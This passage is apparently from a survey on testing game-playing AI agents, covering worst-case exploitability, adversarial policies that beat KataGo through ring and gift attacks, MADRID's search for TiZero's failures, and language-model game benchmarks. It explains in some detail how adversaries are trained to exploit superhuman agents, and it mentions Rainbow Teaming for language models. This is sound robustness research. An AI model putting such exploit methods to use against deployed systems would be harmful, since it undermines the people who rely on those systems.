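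In both systems, however, the opponents are fixed once testing starts. They can react within a match, as the Clean Up agent does when it cleans only if others clean, but they do not learn from one match how to beat the agent in the next. A weakness that the background agents do not exploit in the first episode therefore stays hidden in later ones. Tešić and colleagues found no trend in scores over the 80 episodes of the Melting Pot final, as expected if neither side learns between episodes.

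Melting Pot trains an exploiter against the fixed background agents to find out how much reward an agent can earn when playing with them, so the exploiter approximates a best response to them. Training an exploiter against the focal agents, which are the ones under test, would instead estimate how exploitable they are.

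## Why a new level differs from a new opponent

A test on new levels estimates an agent's average score. An opponent that learns to exploit the agent instead searches for its lowest score, which can be very low even when the average is excellent.

### The average and the minimum

As before, write U(π, θ) for the expected score of policy π on level θ. A generator G draws levels at random, and a test on new levels estimates

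A(π) = average of U(π, θ) over levels θ drawn from G

Now write U(π, ρ) for the expected score of π against an opponent with policy ρ, and let R be the set of opponents that the tester allows. A test with adaptive opponents tries to find

W(π) = minimum of U(π, ρ) over opponents ρ in R

The generator draws levels the same way whichever agent is being tested, so their novelty is procedural. A new opponent can be adversarial because the opponent that minimises the score depends on the agent's policy π, and each agent therefore faces its own worst opponent. Regret-seeking teachers such as PAIRED's also choose levels based on the agent, but the agent then plays the level without an opponent.

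A good average score on levels from G is evidence that the agent will do about as well on more levels from G with the same kinds of co-players. This prediction doesn't extend to levels from another generator, or to an opponent who can choose the circumstances. A known minimum expected score W against the opponents in R guarantees that none of them can push the agent's expected score below W, however much they have learned about the agent. W may be too low an estimate of how the agent will score against opponents who aren't trying to exploit it.

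Exploitability measures how far the minimum falls below the result of optimal play. In a two-player zero-sum game it equals v − W(π), where R contains every possible policy and v is the score that optimal play guarantees against any opponent. Researchers can calculate it exactly in some small games, but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. They can instead train an opponent to beat the agent and record how well it does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that this gives only a lower bound, since a better opponent may exist. Failing to find an opponent that wins therefore doesn't show that the agent has no weakness.

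The average over a sample of levels may be too high or too low, but the error shrinks predictably as the sample grows. A minimum found by search is never too low, but it may be too high by an unknown amount.

### A guard with a habit

Suppose a guard protects two gates. In each round an attacker picks one gate and gets caught if the guard is standing there. A generator supplies a new map every time, with different walls and distances, but on every map the guard stands at the left gate 70 percent of the time.

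An attacker who picks a gate at random runs into this guard with probability

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

An unbiased guard also catches half of such attackers. In fact every guard does, because 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) equals 0.5 whatever the value of p. Over 10,000 new maps the catch rate will typically land within half a percentage point of 50 percent for either guard, and more maps will only confirm that figure. The outcome changes when the attackers stop choosing at random:

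| Attacker | Biased guard catches | Unbiased guard catches |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a gate at random | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the left gate 60% of the time | 54% | 50% |
| Knows the habit and always goes right | 30% | 50% |
| Watches 25 rounds, then picks the gate with less cover | 31% | 50% |

The last attacker does not need to know the guard's habit in advance. Over 25 rounds, there is about a 98 percent chance that the guard stands at the left gate more often than the right, so the attacker nearly always identifies the favored gate. Five rounds are enough 84 percent of the time. The biased guard's exploitability is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the unbiased guard's is 0.

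A log of where the guard stood on the 10,000 maps would show the habit at once. The score did not show it because random attackers gain as much at one gate as they lose at the other. If attackers slightly prefer the left gate, the guard catches 54 percent of them and its habit looks like skill.

Low exploitability is only part of strategic ability, though. The unbiased guard catches 50 percent of attackers however they choose their gates. If attackers go left 60 percent of the time, a guard that noticed this and always stood at the left gate would catch 60 percent. Exploiting a rival's habits is a separate skill, which the side experiment in the card-game tournament tested.

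### Rare failures

The guard's habit was present in all 10,000 rounds, but the random attackers never exploited it. Another kind of weakness appears only in unusual situations, which a random sample may miss.

If an agent fails on a share f of a generator's levels, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives f ≈ 0.0003. A tester who sees no failure in 10,000 levels can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. This bound is strong, but it holds only for that generator and for co-players who behave as they did in the test.

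Suppose an agent always loses from one type of position, which comes up in one game in 100,000 against ordinary players. A test of 10,000 such games will miss it about 90 percent of the time. If an opponent learns to steer nine games in ten into that position, the agent's failure rate rises from 0.001 percent to 90 percent, even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Beating KataGo with weak play

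Go players take turns placing black and white stones, capture groups that they surround, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores what might follow. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

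A match in July 2026 gives an idea of the gap between top human players and KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, became the first person to win a series against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) adds that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game.

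The team led by Tony Wang, a different group from the one that built POET, set out to beat KataGo without playing Go well. Their attack works as follows:

1. They freeze a copy of KataGo as the target. The attacking program, or adversary, can ask the target's network to evaluate any position but cannot read its internal weights. In a game it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.
2. The adversary plays the target and learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
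3. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to versions that search more.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passing too, which ended the game. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's own. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo with a simple rule about when to pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

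They then repeated the attack on the patched program and got a very different adversary. It coaxes KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually puts its own chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often sees the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary's results against the original, unpatched program were:

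| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. If the players take each colour equally often, optimal play wins at least half the games on average, so exploitability can be at most 50 percentage points. KataGo's is at least 47 at 4,096 visits. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

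The adversary also loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of result because it distinguishes an exploit from a stronger player. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the relation is non-transitive. In the spinning-top picture of games, such cycles should be rare among strong players. But the experiments behind that picture used pools of standard search programs, and a program that loses to amateurs would be unlikely to qualify for a top-level tournament. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since it became public in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in that very large sample of ordinary play.

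Once the adversary had found the method, people could copy it. A Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, studied the game records and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The best player in the world, playing ordinary Go, needed a two-stone head start against KataGo.

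Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. People have since used ring attacks to beat both of them, along with two more programs, FineArt and Sai.

### Defences and fresh attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The change worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

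Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network that KataGo uses, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In every case they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

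| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
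| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which uses no ring, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo was trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Training the adversary took about 6 percent as much computation as training the program it beat, though the attack gets weaker when KataGo searches more.

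The nine-round defence shows most clearly how a fixed opponent differs from an adaptive one. After each round, KataGo beat the adversary it had just trained against more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits, and the final version beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. Anyone who stopped testing there would have concluded that the program was robust. But the next adversary still won, using about a quarter of the computation used to train the program. The separately trained adversary, which had never played any of the intermediate versions, needed less than 5 percent of that computation.

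Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computation. In the nine-round procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe, and the defences did make attacks harder. Even so, a person can carry out several of the new attacks, and a novice can quickly learn to avoid a ring.

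Since programs with both types of network share the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. KataGo's training opponent improved whenever KataGo did, but it was always a copy that judged the safety of a ring in the same way, so neither side had much incentive to explore attacks that both misjudged. This kind of autocurriculum provides an opponent that changes but does not necessarily look for the agent's blind spots.

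The new attacks may also be less varied than they seem. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of the research on the forum LessWrong, KataGo's developer notes that the separately trained adversary and the one that beat the transformer still use rings, and doubts that the particular variant matters much. If the developer is right, the programs have one large weakness, which a better design might fix. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers judges ring-shaped groups better. The paper also tests the network against the original ring adversary, but that attack is fixed, and fixed attacks are the easiest to resist.

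*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports that Ke Jie, a champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that playing deliberately badly now beats the strongest programs, even with a nine-stone handicap. This is a player's remark, not a match result.

As a strategic measure, the win rate of a trained adversary meets a different set of requirements from any score in the earlier sections. It meets the requirement for opponents who adapt to the agent. It also meets the first requirement for any Go program whose network the tester can query, though the tester must train an adversary for each program. It is only partly repeatable, because separate training runs produce adversaries of different strength. Neither team checked whether a program that resists attack at Go is also harder to exploit in other games.

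### MADRID: searching for situations the agent handles badly

The Go attacks keep the starting position and search for an opponent. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, which searches for starting positions instead. Several of the researchers had worked on MAESTRO. MADRID uses the open-ended search for levels to test an agent that has finished training.

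The agent under test was TiZero, which plays Google Research Football, a simulated 11-a-side football game. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and was far better than earlier learned agents. Each of its ten outfield players acts on its own observations, while the game's built-in software controls the goalkeepers. A level is a list of starting coordinates for the 20 outfield players and the ball. Play from each level lasts 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match.

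To find out whether TiZero plays a level badly, MADRID needs another team for comparison. It uses 51 reference policies, 48 of which are earlier versions of TiZero saved during training. The other three are the game's own easy, medium and hard bots. MADRID estimates TiZero's regret on a level as

V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

where V is the result for the first-named team, averaged over four attempts. It is 1 if that team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores, and play stops at the first goal. If the reference scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero playing itself gets no goal, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If TiZero also concedes when it plays itself, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum.

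MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is, and keeps one level for each combination of area and reference policy, or 8,160 in all. It fills the archive with random levels and then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a stored level and its reference policy, and shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts.
2. It estimates TiZero's regret on the new level.
3. It stores the new level in the matching place in the archive if that place is empty or holds a level with lower regret.

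Separating the levels by area keeps the search from returning many versions of the same mistake. The search edits levels that already cause trouble, as ACCEL does, but no agent trains on the results.

On purely random levels the estimated regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was better than the reference policies on average. In the finished archive, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero on around 90 percent of levels. Reference policies scored against TiZero about 70 percent of the time. Recordings of the worst levels show several kinds of mistake:

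- TiZero passes to team-mates who are clearly offside and gives away a free kick, where the reference policy keeps the ball and scores.
- Its players sometimes shoot into their own goal without any pressure from the other side.
- Its defenders always sprint and try to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a player who walks with the ball can pass three of them and score.
- It shoots from narrow angles where a small adjustment would give a better chance.
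- It doesn't pass to better-placed team-mates, which even the easy bot does.

The method can only find mistakes that some reference policy avoids. If TiZero and all 51 references misplay a position in the same way, the estimated regret is zero. Most of the references are earlier versions of TiZero, so they probably share some of its weaknesses. Testing against a similar pool of Go programs might not have revealed the ring weakness, because so many Go programs had it. Later versions of TiZero exposed larger regrets than early ones, which also indicates that the measurement depends on which policies are in the pool.

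The regret figures may also be too high. Football involves luck, and MADRID keeps whichever level looks worst over four attempts. A team that scores from a position one time in four will score on all four attempts in about one of every 256 sets of four, and the search tries many positions. The recorded mistakes do not depend on this, but measuring how bad they are would require fresh attempts on the stored levels.

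MADRID adapts the level to the agent it is testing, but the opponent on that level is fixed. It can also place the players anywhere, so an opponent in a real match may be unable to bring about the same position. The Go adversary, by contrast, has to reach its winning position through legal moves from an empty board. The walking attacker is closest to the Go attack, because any opponent can choose to slow down.

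The test could apply to any team of policies with the right inputs, but Samvelyan and colleagues applied it only to TiZero, so there is no ranking to check for repeatability. They also did not test whether the regrets predict results elsewhere. The method has carried over to at least one other field. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis describes Rainbow Teaming, which uses the same kind of archive to collect varied prompts that make a language model misbehave. Its developers had already used it on Meta's Llama 3 models.

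### How much a searched-for weakness is worth

An adaptive test is harder to repeat than an average over levels, and its result depends on how hard the tester searches. Against the nine-round version of KataGo, for example, a separately trained adversary won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, after 1,401 GPU-days of computation. The adversary from the final round won 42 percent at 65,536 visits, where KataGo should be harder to beat. A tester with only the separately trained adversary would have judged the program nearly safe at high visit counts.

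Testers can deal with much of this by reporting the effort as part of the score. Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness partly by how much computation it takes to train an adversary that beats it, and they plot win rates against that computation. The separately trained adversary passed 60 percent wins at 256 visits after 500 processor-days. Another tester can repeat such a measurement with the same amount of computation. Using several adversaries also helps, because one may get stuck. Three of the adversaries in the nine-round procedure did poorly against the versions they had trained on, but the final adversary beat those versions too. The measure is still coarse. It can separate a program that loses to an adversary trained with little computation from one that resists an adversary trained with a lot, but it cannot reliably rank two programs that are close in robustness.

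A different worry is that a weakness found by enormous search may never matter, and some of these weaknesses don't matter much. The passing trick won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, but only 15 percent against KataGo with eight visits, unless the adversary spent more computation on modelling its opponent. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games can ignore the ring attack, but it would matter a great deal to someone who bet money on the program against strangers.

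So the tester has to ask how much computation it takes to find the weakness, what access is needed to exploit it, and whether an opponent can bring it about in ordinary play. By these measures, the ring attack exposes a serious weakness in KataGo. Finding the attack took a fraction of the computation used to train KataGo, and a person can carry it out from an empty board without access to the program. The own goals that MADRID found in TiZero are less serious, since no one has shown that an opponent can set them up.

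The strongest argument for procedural tests is that a broad enough generator will also produce the hard cases. MADRID's experiments partly support this. One comparison method drew only random levels, never editing old ones, and kept the worst level in each place in the archive. It did nearly as well as MADRID early on and fell behind only later. Random football positions therefore include many that TiZero plays badly, although the average over them showed no weakness.

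Breadth makes the average score less sensitive to each hard case, because each case gets a smaller share of the draws. If an agent fails on one level in a million, a tester needs about three million draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing a single failure, and the failures lower the average by only a millionth of the points lost in each one. The generator also has to vary whatever the agent's weakness depends on. No range of maps would have exposed the guard at the gates, because the test needed attackers who prefer the right-hand gate. A generator could supply them by drawing attackers with many different habits, but the guard would still average 50 percent if their preferences balanced. The tester would then have to look for the attacker who did best, which is a search for the agent's weakness using a fixed list of opponents instead of one that learns.

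## Generated games as tests of language models

Most of the agents described so far could only take tests built around their own sensors and controls, and they had usually trained in the same environment first. A general language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and pick a move from a list, so a game generator is useful as a test as well as a curriculum.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed games as a way to measure general intelligence, partly because an algorithm can generate them at many levels of difficulty. But they had no player that could take up a new game without training. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games whose rules the player normally has to discover, shows how far models have come toward this. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the games without the rules, and 69 when given a short description of the rules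 but no advice on strategy.

### Games that models already know

Models may have memorised well-known games from their training text, and the web contains millions of chess games. It is hard to tell how much this matters. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well four models could work out a game position seven steps ahead. On ordinary checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers overlapped with the correct position by 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. On two smaller boards, which ought to be easier, the overlap fell to 0.48 and 0.36. This drop is consistent with models relying on familiar games. But Gemini scored 0.90 on a checkers variant with new goals, and Llama 3.3 did better on the small boards than on the full one.

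Knowledge of existing games can also mislead a model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which GPT-5.5 mistook a puzzle about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout and scored zero. Newer systems make such mistakes less often. *DiG-bench* reports that a system built on Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

A generator can avoid the problem by producing new levels under fixed rules, as POET does, or by changing the rules, so that each generated game is a new environment. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes varying a game's logic from generating another level. The tests below change the rules, and they are meant to measure the general knowledge of strategy that a model can still bring to such games.

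### gg-bench: games written by a language model

Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had a language model write the games. Their benchmark, gg-bench, came out of four steps:

1. OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games, the code for each game and a description of every possible move. This cost $1,162.
2. Automatic filters removed games with too many possible moves, code that crashed and games that ran past 100 moves.
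3. For each game, a small neural network trained for a million steps by playing against earlier versions of itself. When it plays, it also simulates 100 games from the current position before choosing a move.
4. The researchers matched four saved versions of each network against one another. They kept the game only if one version beat another more than 80 percent of the time, and they used the loser as the opponent for language models.

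The last step left 126 games. It guarantees that each opponent can be beaten, since the stronger versions won 91 percent of their games against the ones chosen as opponents. A low score therefore can't be the result of facing a perfect opponent.

A language model's score is its average win rate over 30 games of each kind. Models that answered without a separate reasoning phase, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won between 7 and 10 percent. Among reasoning models, o3-mini won 31 percent, DeepSeek-R1 33 percent and o1 36 percent. In one game that o1 lost, it traded pieces but left another on its starting square, and the opponent advanced through the undefended side. These scores date from May 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, which are several generations newer.

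The filters also shaped what the benchmark measures. Combat games fell from 31 percent of o1's original set to 9 percent of the final one, probably because it is hard to program their winning conditions correctly, while number games rose from 20 to 37 percent. The quality of the games depends on the model that writes them. When Verma and colleagues repeated the process with GPT-4o, only ten of 1,000 games survived, and eight of those were close copies of noughts and crosses. They expect stronger models to write harder games, which would let them renew the benchmark once models master it. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 supports this, but it covers only two models.

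gg-bench meets the requirement that outside agents can enter, because any model that reads text can take the test. Its ranking is repeatable only in broad terms, because the margins of error of the three reasoning models overlap. The opponents stop learning before the test begins. Verma and colleagues did not check whether win rates predict results in other strategic situations.

The many traditional games that few people play are another source. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) turned rules from Wikipedia into 360 playable games, including Achi, an alignment game from Ghana. These games suit the paper's purpose of testing game-playing algorithms, but they would be a less clean test of language models, because the models have very probably read the same Wikipedia pages.

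### How GENSTRAT draws its games

Shadarevian and colleagues built their generator, GENSTRAT, from tested parts, so no language model has to invent a whole game. All its benchmark games are two-player betting games with hidden cards. The family includes Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and extends it with auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to peek at the opponent's hand.

The generator first randomly chooses the order of the phases, including branches that depend on conditions such as who has more chips. It then chooses the deck, the hand sizes, the betting order and the scoring rules. Each part comes with its own rule text, so the program assembles the rulebook along with the game. Anyone with the seed number and settings can rebuild the game exactly.

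Random combinations often make bad games, so the program plays each one 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a game if

- a player makes more than ten moves on average,
- one seat wins more than 65 percent of the deals that have a winner,
- more than 40 percent of the conditions are almost always true or almost always false,
- play rarely reaches more than 20 percent of the phases, or
- some branch can never occur.

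Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 of these for the benchmark by repeatedly adding the game that differed most from those already chosen on six rough measures of difficulty.

In one of the 50 games, two players each get three cards from a deck of eight and start with ten chips, three of which go into the pot. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 percent risk of losing a chip. If one of the players, Alice, holds a king after the betting, both players may swap a card with the other. The higher total wins, but a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three. A hand of kings is therefore weak even though it looks strong, and players have to consider the later swap while betting.

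### Five measures of difficulty

Shadarevian and colleagues describe each game along five axes, which they compute from simulated play before any language model takes part. The simulated players are one that moves at random and the better half of 200 randomly drawn strategies. These are the axes:

- State space is the number of different situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale.
- Temporal contingency is how much the best action depends on later play and unseen cards.
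- Opponent dependence is how much the comparison between actions changes from one opponent to another.
- Information is how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when it plans.
- Precision is the cost of choosing an action close to the best one, such as a slightly different bet.

Temporal contingency turned out to matter most. To measure it, the researchers take a decision and calculate the result of each action a in many contexts c, where a context fixes the hidden cards and how both players will act later. The variance of these results splits into three parts:

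V(total) = V(action) + V(context) + V(action × context)

V(action) is large if one action is better on average, and V(context) is large if some contexts lead to better outcomes whatever the player does. V(action × context) measures how much the context changes which action is better. Temporal contingency is the share V(action × context) / V(total), averaged over the decisions in a game.

Suppose that a player can bet or check, and that the opponent will later either fold or raise:

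| Action | Opponent folds | Opponent raises | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Check | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | +2.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

Both actions average +1, so V(action) is 0. The context averages lie 1.5 above and below the overall average, so V(context) is 1.5² = 2.25. The total variance of the four results is (3² + 3² + 0 + 0) / 4 = 4.5, which leaves 2.25 for the interaction. Temporal contingency is 2.25 / 4.5 = 0.5.

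The name slightly overstates what the measure captures, as Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge. If a player bets on a hidden coin and the game then ends, the measure is 1, even though the player has no later moves to plan. A high value may reflect hidden information, such as unseen cards, as much as a need to plan ahead.

### The tournament

Twelve models played 40,412 matches, always in pairs with the seats swapped. Nine entered in April and May 2026 and three more in September. To turn the results into ratings, Shadarevian and colleagues fitted

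margin = αᵢ − αⱼ + error

where the margin is the chips that model i gains minus the chips that model j gains, and each α is a model's strength. The strengths add up to zero, so a strength of 0 is average for this field.

| Model | All 50 games | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | +0.74 |
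| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 |

The ranking separates groups of models better than it separates models ranked close together. The September models each played only three to five opponents, so their ratings are the least certain, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over the next three models could be due to chance.

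The hardest games separate the models better than the full set does, though by less than the chip counts suggest. The gap between the best and worst models is 3.3 chips per game on all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest, or 1.7 times as much. Llama alone does not account for this, because the gap between first place and eleventh also more than doubles, from 1.27 to 2.74. The comparison is partly circular, since the researchers chose the hardest games with a formula fitted to the models' own results. But when they chose games by temporal contingency alone, which does not depend on those results, the gap was still 5.2. Hard games also tend to have bigger stakes. When the researchers rescaled each game by how much its payoffs vary under random play, the gap on the hardest games was 1.35 times the overall gap, and the most conservative rescaling gave 1.12 times.

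Some of the games' difficulty comes from reading the rulebooks, which run from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters and are longer for games with more possible situations (a larger state space). When Shadarevian and colleagues adjusted for rulebook length, Llama's disadvantage in games with a large state space shrank by more than half. An audit also found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks left out or misstated a detail, such as whether a prize card was random. The researchers corrected the text and replayed 542 matches on the same deals, and no model moved to a different tier.

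### Checks on the ranking

GENSTRAT's games are small enough that the researchers could calculate a Nash equilibrium for 27 of the 50, which is impossible in Go. Ten models played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies. The five strongest broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra gave up nothing in 99.1 percent of the decisions the researchers could score.

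A player can break even against an equilibrium strategy and still be easy to exploit. The biased guard also broke even against attackers who chose a gate at random, which is how an equilibrium attacker would choose.

The models do have habits of this kind. At points where the equilibrium strategy chooses at random, the researchers gave each model the identical prompt ten times, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at just 9 percent of those points. In these games, an opponent who knew the habit could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra and 0.06 against the top models on average. These estimates assume the model plays perfectly everywhere else, so the full exploitability is probably higher. The largest games, where the models differ most, are also too big to solve.

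The ranking held up well on games that no model had played:

| New games | Rank correlation with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games from the same generator | 0.96 |
| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Card game with secret objectives and accusations | 0.88 |
| Card game about drafting from a market | 0.66 |
| Card game of timing and bluffing | 0.84 |
| Board game with hidden information | 0.79 |
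| Repeated competition between two sellers | 0.78 |
| Contract negotiation | 0.82 |
| The last six games pooled | 0.95 |

For the ten fresh games, Shadarevian and colleagues fixed their predictions before any match took place.

A ranking could carry over simply because better models are better at everything. To test this, the researchers used LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the benchmark and 0.72 with the six new games. The partial correlation removes what two rankings share with a third:

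(0.95 − 0.75 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.72²)) ≈ 0.89

The published figure is 0.90, calculated from unrounded numbers and the same ten models throughout. The benchmark therefore measures something that general popularity does not. But with only ten models, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00.

Much of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models. GPT-6 Astra was clearly first on average across the six new games, while the next three models on the benchmark were almost level. Claude Fable 5.1 came first of ten in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. In negotiation, the benchmark predicted how much a model would earn for itself (0.82) much better than how much value the two sides would create together (0.54).

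### What GENSTRAT shows about opponents

The side experiment from the first section tested whether models can use knowledge of an opponent. Three language models wrote complete strategies as programs for 20 of the games. Other models played against the programs on identical deals, with and without a description of the strategy. Having the description improved their results by 0.72 chips per game, with a 95 percent interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

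On five solved games, the researchers could compare the models' play with the best possible response, scoring the worst response 0 and the best 1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with a description of the rival's strategy and 0.81 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. Scores just above 1 are due to sampling error. The strong models could exploit a rival almost perfectly once they knew its strategy, but the experiment did not test whether they could work out the strategy by playing.

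The tournament gave the models little reason to think about their opponents. The gap between the six best models and the three worst was 1.89 chips per game wider in the third of games with the highest temporal contingency than in the third with the lowest, but it shrank as opponent dependence rose. Shadarevian and colleagues also had a language model grade about 9,800 samples of reasoning. Planning ahead was associated with better results in games that called for it, as was reasoning about one's own cards, but reasoning about the opponent was not.

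One small game has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and everybody knows who holds the queen. A player who bets against the queen must therefore have the king or be bluffing with the jack. In equilibrium, the player with the jack bluffs nine times in 13, and the holder of the queen does equally well by calling or folding. In the tournament hardly anyone bluffed, so folding the queen was right, and GPT-5.4 folded. GPT-6 Astra bluffed against Llama, which called every time, and lost six chips per bluff. Astra's strength in this game was −0.95, although it ranked first overall. It could have learned to stop bluffing after a few deals against the same rival, but the models played single deals without memory.

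The games may also offer too little to learn. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated how much a player would gain at a typical decision by choosing the best action against one known opponent instead of the best action against all opponents. In every game, the gain was at most 0.05 standard deviations of the game's payoff. However, their simulated opponents were mostly random strategies, and a player could gain more against a deliberate programmed strategy.

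GENSTRAT is a strong procedural test. It can draw new games whenever the old ones become too easy, its ranking predicts results on games drawn later, and its tests outside the betting family are the best evidence in this field that scores carry over. It is a weak adversarial test because neither the generator nor the rivals adapt to the model under test. Many of the games are small, so researchers could ask a model for its move in every situation and calculate its exploitability directly, at least in the games they have solved.

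Another remedy is to let a model play repeatedly, but what it learns depends on what stays the same from one play to the next. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has agents play 20 text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules, such as one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Agents play each game for five or ten episodes, and half the games change their visible details while keeping the same rule. The benchmark measures how well an agent learns a game, but does not test it against an opponent that is also learning about the agent.

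### Game Arena: old games and changing opponents

Kaggle Game Arena lets rivals learn about each other, but it uses familiar games. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched it, notes that tests judged by people avoid memorisation and saturation but depend on subjective preferences. Wins and losses in games are objective, and the opponents improve as the models do.

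*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for chess, poker and Werewolf, an eight-player deception game in which two secret werewolves try to survive the other players' votes. In the poker tournament, the largest of the three, each of ten models played every other model in a match of 20,000 hands, for a total of 45 matches and 900,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time.

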